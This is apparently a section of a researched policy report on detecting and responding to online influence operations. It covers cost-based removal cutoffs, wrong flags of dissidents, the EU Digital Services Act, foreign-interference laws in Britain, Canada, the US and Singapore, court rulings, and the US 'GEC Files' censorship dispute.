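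Reports on influence operations often treat effort, reach and changed opinion as the same thing. Effort is what the operators put in, such as accounts, posts, articles and money. Reach is how many people saw, shared or searched for the material. Changed opinion is the difference between what people think or do after an operation and what they would have thought or done without it.

| | Midterm networks, 2022 | Storm-1516's Zelensky stories |
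|---|---|---|
| Effort | 1,955 accounts, 705,864 tweets | 11 stories, spread largely by paid influencers |
| Reach | 84% of tweets had no likes | 7.6% of posts about the couple in the week of release |
| Changed opinion | Not measured | Not measured |

Effort is the easiest to count and the least informative. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied a Russian-backed website before and after it adopted AI tools. The site's output doubled and its articles remained as persuasive as before, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*. The operators benefit if people read the extra articles, but counting articles cannot show whether anybody did.

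A change in opinion is the hardest effect to measure. Earlier studies of the Internet Research Agency compared people who had seen its messages with similar people who had not, and found no change in attitudes or votes. Warren and colleagues accept that result but argue that it may miss indirect effects, because someone who hears the story about Zelensky's yacht from a friend counts as unexposed. They may be right, but their own study does not measure opinion, so it cannot show that these effects exist.

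### Where to set the cutoff

A platform has to decide how sure it must be before it removes an account. Let $p$ be the probability that the account belongs to an operation, $F$ the cost of removing a genuine account and $M$ the cost of missing an operated one. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Removing the account does harm only if it is genuine, so the expected cost is $(1-p)F$. Leaving it does harm only if it is operated, so the expected cost is $pM$. Removal is the cheaper choice when

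$$(1-p)F < pM \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If removing a genuine account is four times as bad as missing an operated one, the cutoff is 4/5, or 0.8.

The detector in the earlier example flagged 900 operated accounts and 9,990 genuine ones. With $M$ = 1 and $F$ = 4, removing them all would cost 39,960, and leaving them all would cost 900. After a second, independent check, 810 operated accounts and about 100 genuine ones were still flagged. Removing those would cost about 400, against 810 for leaving them, so the platform should remove them.

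The platform can also do something milder, such as reducing an account's spread or asking its owner for verification. Suppose this costs a genuine user $f$ and prevents a fraction $e$ of the harm an operated account would do. It is better than doing nothing when

$$p > \frac{f}{f+eM}$$

If a verification request causes a genuine user 0.25 units of harm and prevents half the harm from an operation, the cutoff is 0.25 / 0.75, or about 0.33. The cutoff is lower for the milder action because a mistake does less damage, even though the action also prevents less harm. The expected harm at four levels of suspicion is as follows.

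| Probability that the account is operated | Leave it | Ask for verification | Remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | **0.20** | 0.30 | 3.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.38** | 2.00 |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | **0.46** | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.49 | **0.20** |

Under the simple formula, the platform would choose removal at 0.85, but verification now has a lower expected loss. Adding this milder option raises the cutoff for removal from 0.8 to about 0.88, because the platform is no longer choosing only between removal and doing nothing.

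These numbers suit a user who can show a passport without worrying. A dissident who hides her name from her government might put the harm of verification at 2 instead of 0.25, which would make her cutoff 0.8, the same as for outright removal. Users cannot appeal reduced spread if they do not know about it. During a crackdown, hiding a witness's video for two days may do nearly as much harm as deleting it.

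### Where the formula fails

$F$ and $M$ have no agreed values, and the people who choose them are rarely harmed by both kinds of error. A company that fears a hearing about Russian trolls more than a complaint from a Tunisian blogger may act as if $M$ were four times $F$, which lowers the cutoff to 0.2. A government that wants a protest to end may count the removal of a real protester as a benefit. If it sets $F$ at zero or below and follows the formula, it will remove any account that has even the slightest chance of belonging to an influence operation.

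An account's reach raises both $M$ and $F$, so the cutoff moves only if reach raises one by a larger proportion than the other. An operated account that nobody reads does almost no harm, so if $M$ falls to 0.1 while $F$ stays at 4, the cutoff rises to 0.98. That is sensible for most of the midterm accounts. But an account with 630,000 followers should not automatically get a lower cutoff, because if it turns out to be genuine, many more people lose an account they chose to follow.

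The formula also treats each account separately. Removing one member of a protest group may do little harm, while removing all 40 of its organisers on the same night could end the protest. Leaving one of an operation's thousand accounts in place may also do no harm.

An acceptable average can hide serious errors in one group. Suppose a platform flags 1,000 accounts and 900 are run by influence operations, a precision of 90 per cent. Operations run 840 of the 850 accounts that post in English, but only 60 of the 150 that post in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia. The list as a whole passes the 0.8 cutoff, but the probability that a flagged Tigrinya account is run by an operation is only 0.4. Removing all 150 Tigrinya accounts would do 360 units of harm, four for each of the 90 genuine accounts, while leaving them up would do 60, one for each account run by an operation.

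The platform could estimate $p$ separately for each language, but it may have too few confirmed examples in Tigrinya to do so reliably. Exiles who post in Tigrinya may also have more to lose from a wrong flag, which would justify a higher cutoff for that language. But announcing the higher cutoff would give operators a reason to start posting in Tigrinya.

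## Which safeguards limit wrong flags and political misuse?

A well-chosen cutoff helps little if the evidence behind the score is bad. Platforms and researchers can check that evidence before removing anyone, and limit or reverse the harm from mistakes afterwards. Companies have published very little about how well these practices work.

### Checks before a removal

The simplest check is to run a detector on people known to be genuine, which guards against mistaking real people for fakes. This safeguard has the best evidence of any. When Pantè and colleagues compared state-run accounts with ordinary users, they found no statistical sign of the cooperation between states that earlier researchers had reported. But a platform that wants to protect protesters has to test its detector on protesters, such as union members who agree to take part and can prove their identity.

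A platform would need to test its detector on many genuine accounts to show that it rarely flags them. If the detector flags none in a sample of $n$ genuine accounts, its false positive rate is probably below about $3/n$. In the earlier example of a million accounts, a false positive rate of 0.09 per cent meant that half of the flagged accounts were genuine. To show that its detector does at least that well, the platform would need to test it on more than 3,300 protesters' accounts without flagging any.

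Human review also addresses false positives, which Grégoire expects from any detection method and thinks only people can eliminate. How well reviewers do this depends on what they look for. Grégoire's checklist includes accounts that switch languages abruptly, use several non-Latin alphabets, or make repeated mistakes in a language the owner should know well. An Eritrean refugee in Tel Aviv who posts in Tigrinya, Arabic and Hebrew uses three such alphabets. Grégoire warns that these signs prove nothing on their own and are stronger evidence when several connected accounts share them, but connected accounts in a refugee community would share them too.

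The evidence on human review is mixed. YouTube reversed far more removals after it sent reviewers home in 2020, yet human moderators at Twitter wrongly suspended people who were tracking Russian troops. Review probably helps most when the reviewer has evidence the software lacked, for instance from calling the union.

Investigators can also state separately how sure they are that accounts are coordinated, that their owners are hiding who they are, and that a foreign power directs them. Grégoire's guide is one of a set of four, with separate guides for assessing coordination, source, authenticity and impact. If investigators are 90 per cent sure of each of the three judgements, and the judgements are independent, they should be only 73 per cent sure that all three are right. An announcement of a "foreign influence operation" with a single confidence level does not show this difference.

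Separate statements mainly protect against calling a domestic campaign foreign, but politicians may ignore the separation. In 2018 Facebook declined to name a country behind the Washington event, and senators named Russia the same day.

### Limiting and reversing the damage

If a fake organiser has joined a real protest, the platform can remove the fake account and leave the genuine organisers in charge. This avoids removing genuine participants, and it worked for the Egyptian page that Facebook restored in 2010 under a new administrator. EFF wanted Facebook to develop a consistent policy that would give genuine participants a say in how their page is run. An operator could still keep some influence through an account that looks real. But removing everyone does not reliably keep operators out, since many of the removed Nicaraguan accounts later returned.

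EFF also wants users to be able to challenge a removal before it happens. It helped write the Santa Clara Principles, minimum standards for content moderation that call for human review and a "meaningful and timely opportunity" to present more information. But advance notice would give operators time to delete evidence. A platform could avoid this by suspending the fake accounts at once, keeping their data, and giving the genuine co-hosts a day to respond before acting on the event. No platform is known to have measured how many mistakes this would prevent.

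Appeals uncover only the mistakes that affect people who appeal. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 accounts, of which 100 are genuine. If 30 of the genuine users appeal and 20 win, the platform will report that it reversed 2 per cent of its decisions, although 10 per cent were wrong. Appeals may also favour people with contacts, as happened in Tunisia. To appeal effectively, users need to know what they are accused of. If Facebook tells a musician only that she is "ineligible", she cannot know whether to send a passport, a concert poster or proof that she never worked for a publicity firm.

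Releasing the removed posts lets outsiders check the platform's claims about who ran the accounts and how much they mattered. DiResta, who did this work at the Stanford Internet Observatory, recalls that the outside evidence sometimes supported a platform's description of a network and sometimes did not, though she doesn't say how often. Releasing the posts also harms anyone the platform removed by mistake, because it publishes their posts in a file of propaganda. Twitter reduced this harm in its public files by replacing the names of smaller accounts with codes, but this also made it harder for friends of a wrongly removed user to spot the mistake.

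### What European law requires of platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act, fully in force since February 2024, makes several of these practices compulsory. A platform that suspends an account must give the user a statement of reasons, including the facts it relied on and whether software made the decision. It must generally do the same when it reduces the visibility of a user's posts, such as a campaigner's. The user has at least six months to complain, and the platform may not decide the complaint by software alone.

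If she loses, she can go to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator, usually at little or no cost. The platform does not have to follow the body's decision. Dublin-based Appeals Centre Europe reported in 2025 that it had overturned about three quarters of the platform decisions it ruled on. That figure does not show how often platforms are wrong overall, because it includes cases that users won by default when the platform did not supply the disputed content, and because people with good cases are more likely to apply.

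The right to complain is also less useful if users can't submit evidence. In October 2025 the European Commission made a preliminary finding, which Meta disputed, that Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users explain their appeals or attach supporting material. Orsinger, the activist who had helped run the Resisters page, would have needed to do both.

The Act requires platforms to publish indicators of their automated moderation's accuracy and possible rate of error. These are closer to what a dissident needs than a total of removals, but a single figure, such as an overall reversal rate, would hide how often a detector flags dissidents. The Act's largest gap is that it protects only users in the EU, so a blogger in Tunis cannot use it to demand reasons from Facebook, even though a Tunisian blogger in Paris can.

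Researchers gained wider access to platform data under the Act in October 2025, when those approved by a regulator could start requesting internal data on risks such as election manipulation. With this data they could in principle count wrong removals, which no outsider has been able to do. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing access to public data.

The Act also provides for emergencies, when wrong flags are most likely. If a crisis seriously threatens public security or health, the Commission may require very large platforms to assess their role in it and take proportionate measures, initially for up to three months. A board of national regulators must recommend this, the Commission must publish its decision, and each platform chooses its own measures. These limits matter because officials may exaggerate their powers in a crisis. After riots in France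 in July 2023, Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible, said that platforms could face a ban if they failed to remove calls for revolt immediately, but the Act allows only a temporary suspension, as a last resort and through a court.

### Who decides that a campaign is foreign

These duties bind platforms, but governments often apply the foreign label. Four countries differ in who makes that decision and how much evidence they require.

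| Country | Who decides | What they must find | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Courts for a conviction, platforms for a removal | Proof beyond reasonable doubt in court, "reasonable grounds to infer" on a platform | Courts, or a complaint to the platform |
| Canada | Five senior civil servants | A threat to a free and fair election | Later reviews |
| United States | The Justice Department | High confidence that a foreign government is responsible | None that a court must enforce |
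| Singapore | The home affairs minister | Suspicion of foreign involvement, and a public interest in acting | A tribunal, with very limited court review |

Britain's National Security Act 2023 created an offence of foreign interference, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. Prosecutors must show that someone used coercion, misrepresentation or an otherwise criminal act, and either meant to interfere with something like an election or was reckless about doing so. A pensioner who repeats the Russian government's arguments under her own name has therefore not committed this offence. Prosecutors must also show a link to a foreign power, but intending to benefit that power is enough, even if nobody directs or pays the person. A man who posts as a fictitious nurse to swing an election towards a party he thinks will help Russia could be guilty even if he has had no contact with Russia.

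The Online Safety Act 2023 makes foreign interference a "priority" offence. Since March 2025, platforms have had to take proportionate steps to keep material that amounts to this offence from users and to remove it swiftly once they know about it. To treat material as illegal, they need only reasonable grounds to infer that each element of the offence is present, including the person's state of mind. Platforms must also consider freedom of expression and accept complaints from users they have wrongly restricted, but a company that neglects its duties faces fines of up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue. An employee at a platform must therefore infer an intention that a prosecutor might take months to prove. Many companies will probably avoid judging intention by removing the account under their own rules on fake identities.

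In 2019, Canada set up a panel of five senior civil servants, including the heads of the justice and foreign ministries, for its federal elections. The panel announces an incident only if its members agree that the incident threatens a free and fair election. They consider how confident officials are in the intelligence and the incident's likely effect. Ministers cannot order or veto an announcement, so they cannot use the panel to discredit a protest during a campaign.

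The panel made no announcement in 2019, 2021 or 2025, but silence can leave voters uninformed. In 2021 false claims about Kenny Chiu, a Conservative candidate, circulated in Chinese-language media, and officials could not establish that Beijing had directed them. Chiu lost his seat, and voters learned of the officials' suspicions only long afterwards. In 2025 a government task force used regular briefings to describe smaller operations, including one on the messaging app WeChat, without declaring that the election was in danger. Graded warnings like these give officials an option between silence and alarm.

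The US Justice Department's written policy is strict. Its internal manual allows it to publicly identify a foreign influence operation only if it can attribute the activity to a foreign government with high confidence. Partisan considerations "must play no role" in that decision. The policy doesn't cover disinformation from unknown or domestic sources unless those sources act for a foreign government. These rules have been in place since September 2018, as the original text in Jurecic (2018), in *Document*, shows.

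Officials who follow this policy cannot call a protest a foreign operation just because a rival state's broadcasters like it. But the manual is internal guidance and gives a wrongly accused group no right to sue. It binds only one department, so it did not apply to the interior secretary when he called opposition to data centres "foreign-sourced". The department must have high confidence, but it does not have to show the public the basis for that confidence.

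Singapore's Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Act of 2021 requires much less. The home affairs minister can order platforms to block accounts or content if the minister suspects that someone is acting for a "foreign principal" and considers the order to be in the public interest. A foreign principal can be any foreigner, not only a government. If a Singaporean student agrees with a friend in Melbourne to post in support of a campaign against the death penalty, the minister could have grounds to act without suspecting that any state was involved.

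People who receive an order can appeal to a tribunal chaired by a senior judge, but the president appoints its members on the cabinet's advice. The ordinary courts may consider only whether officials followed the required procedure, not whether the suspicion was reasonable. In July 2024 the government used the law to block 95 accounts it linked to Guo Wengui, an exiled Chinese businessman. It accused them of coordinated posts alleging foreign influence over Singapore's choice of prime minister. The accusation may well have been right, but if it was wrong, a court could not have overturned the order for weak evidence.

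### What European courts have ruled

European judges have been more willing to examine the substance of foreign-agent laws. In June 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a 2017 Hungarian law that required organisations to register and publish details of their donors once their foreign support passed a threshold. The court accepted that transparency about funding can be a legitimate aim, but objected that the law treated all such organisations as potential threats because of where their money came from, without evidence of a real danger. Hungary repealed the law in 2021 and later created the Sovereignty Protection Office, which the European Commission challenged in a new case.

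In *Ecodefence and Others v. Russia* in June 2022, the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia's "foreign agent" law violated the freedom of association of the 73 organisations that had brought the case. A group could be labelled a "foreign agent" without proof that a foreigner controlled it, and terms such as "political activity" were too vague for a group to know what would count. In *Kobaliya and Others v. Russia* in October 2024, the court extended its criticism to the law's treatment of journalists and other individuals, and concluded that the law served to punish and intimidate more than to inform the public.

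Both courts asked whether the label was true of the particular organisation, a question governments had avoided. The rulings have not helped Russians much, because Russia stopped being bound by the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022 and does not carry out the judgments. Georgia is still bound by the convention, and organisations there have challenged its 2024 law before the European Court of Human Rights.

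### Government tips and the censorship charge

A government that cannot legally remove a post can still tell a platform about it. Critics say American officials used such tips, along with threats, to censor their opponents. Officials and many researchers reply that they were passing on information that platforms could ignore.

The leading case is *Murthy v. Missouri*, in which Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users alleged that officials had pressed platforms to suppress posts about Covid-19 and the 2020 election. A federal appeals court largely agreed that officials had coerced or significantly encouraged the platforms. In June 2024 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling by six votes to three because the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning they had not shown the kind of injury needed to seek an order against the government.

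To have standing, a plaintiff had to link one official's pressure on one platform to the later suppression of her own posts, and show that this was likely to happen again. The platforms had begun restricting the plaintiffs' Covid posts before the communications that the plaintiffs complained about. The majority accepted that the government had played a role in at least some moderation decisions, but found that the platforms had their own reasons to act and often used their own judgement.

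The ruling therefore did not clear the officials. In his dissent, Justice Alito (2024) cites a record that Facebook began removing posts about a laboratory origin of Covid-19 in February 2021 in response to "tense conversations with the new Administration". This is good evidence that the administration influenced one Facebook policy, but it does not show that every tip was a threat, and the posts concerned a virus, not a suspected foreign operation. Fortune (2024) reported that Louisiana's attorney general, Liz Murrill, complained that the majority had given the government "a free pass".

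After Donald Trump returned to office, the government settled Missouri v. Biden. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *Consent Decree*, which the parties signed in March 2026, bars three health and cybersecurity bodies from threatening to punish five platforms for not removing protected speech. It lasts ten years, and Particle News reports that the judge approved it. Senator Eric Schmitt, who had started the case as Missouri's attorney general, said the settlement "concludes" that the government censored Americans (Office of Senator Eric Schmitt's *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026)), but the decree contains no such admission.

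The decree gives dissenters only narrow protection. It covers only the plaintiffs' posts, and the bodies it binds may still give platforms information that the companies "are free to use as they wish". It does not bind the FBI, which passed on Ukraine's list of accounts in 2022, or the State Department, which announced the doubtful Chinese network in 2020. If a body breaks the decree, the court can order it to withdraw a statement but cannot fine it.

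### The "GEC Files"

The same dispute arose again in August 2026 over the Global Engagement Center (GEC), the State Department office that had presented that Chinese network. Sarah Rogers, the department's under secretary for public diplomacy, released documents that she said exposed a "censorship-by-proxy operation". According to Rogers, the GEC was not allowed to target Americans' speech, so it passed that work to the Election Integrity Partnership, a group of research organisations that included the Stanford Internet Observatory.

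DiResta (2026), who helped lead the partnership, answers in *The “GEC Files” Don’t Show a Censorship Operation* that the GEC's 15 tips were a small part of the 639 relevant reports the partnership examined. The researchers forwarded only nine of the 15 to platforms, which then decided for themselves how to respond. Platforms took no detectable action on 65 per cent of all the web addresses the partnership reported to them, whatever the original source. They labelled 21 per cent, removed 13 per cent and put a warning screen or similar barrier in front of 1 per cent.

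These figures are hard to reconcile with mass censorship on the GEC's behalf. DiResta explains that after the election, researchers counted the 475,581 tweets mentioned in Rogers's thread to measure how far a rumour had spread. The total, which seemed to support the censorship claim, was therefore not a count of posts for removal. The records are public, so critics can count the reports themselves.

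The critics have a better argument about one report, in which a GEC analyst sent the partnership tweets about leaked video calls among American activists. The analyst noted that he or she could not investigate further because Americans might be involved, but sent the tweets because such material was "ripe for foreign proxy media amplification". Three days later the analyst reported that the Russian outlet Sputnik was spreading the story. Even so, almost any bitter domestic argument is ripe for foreign amplification, so this reason puts few limits on what an office can report.

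The partnership was also closer to the government than an ordinary academic project. Poynter (2022) reports that researchers set it up in consultation with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps protect elections, after four Stanford students had interned there. Shellenberger (2023), a journalist and one of the main critics, told Congress that CISA "created" it. That goes further than Poynter's account, but a citizen whose post the partnership reported could reasonably ask how independent it was.

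DiResta's reply also covers only one channel. *'This occurred DURING Trump 45'* (McAfee, 6 December 2026) describes newly released emails from May 2020 in which Mark Lenzi, a State Department official, listed more than a dozen Twitter accounts as controlled by the Russian government. Lenzi wanted Twitter to delete them. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence sent the matter to the FBI, and an FBI agent forwarded it to Twitter. No public evidence shows that Russia controlled any of the accounts, and the owner of one says Twitter never suspended it.

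Twitter's own judgement may have been the safeguard that worked in that case. Rules the government adopted later would have stopped the email before it reached Twitter. Under procedures the FBI introduced in February 2024, officials could report an account to a platform only if specific and credible facts gave them high confidence that a foreign actor was covertly behind it. According to the Justice Department's *Foreign Malign Influence* page, officials also had to make clear that they were not asking for any action and would not punish a company for its choice. Lenzi's email, as McAfee describes it, asked for deletion and offered no such facts.

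### What the cutbacks removed

The FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force applied those rules for less than a year. The Justice Department adopted them ahead of the 2024 election, and Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the task force in February 2025 to free resources and "end risks of further weaponization", according to CyberScoop (2025). Congress had already let the GEC's authority lapse. The Stanford Internet Observatory shut down after lawsuits and congressional demands that, by DiResta's account, cost the university more than a million dollars.

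Critics had understandable reasons to welcome some of this. Officials had sent platforms several mistaken lists, and closing an office stops it from sending more. Senator Rand Paul, who was about to chair the committee that later released Lenzi's emails, was already investigating whether the GEC's funding and activities had violated the First Amendment (Paul, 2024). People who had learned they were on secret lists had little reason to trust promises of better procedures. The Justice Department (2026) now takes a similar view. When it settled another such lawsuit in May, it said that government-encouraged censorship had "suppressed wide swaths of protected speech".

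But the same cuts removed people who checked accusations, such as the Stanford researchers who had studied Twitter's takedowns. Nobody outside X could check its 2026 announcement about Chinese accounts in the same way. X had ended free research access to its data in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts, in 2024. Wrongly flagged dissidents are safer if officials send fewer bad tips, but worse off if nobody outside the company can examine its evidence.

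Election officials also lost help. In earlier federal elections, CISA ran a war room with state and local officials and told the public about foreign campaigns, but it was largely absent from the November 2026 midterms, according to Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Sources told DiMolfetta (2026), in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, that federal cooperation with states and companies had weakened. Some of the work moved to the armed forces. In September, the defence secretary ordered military cyber and intelligence agencies to prioritise defending the election (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Hegseth orders cyber, intelligence agencies to prioritize election defense*). Those agencies may be good at finding foreign operators, but they seldom publish the evidence an accused American would need to respond.

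Politicians kept making accusations in the meantime. In July 2026, Trump alleged in a televised address that China had sought to influence the 2020 election, but he offered no evidence that anyone had disrupted a vote, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* (2026). The State Department also seems to want some of the lost expertise back. Five days after Rogers published her files, one of its contractors advertised for an analyst to investigate coordinated influence campaigns and map bot networks, with help from universities and civil society groups.
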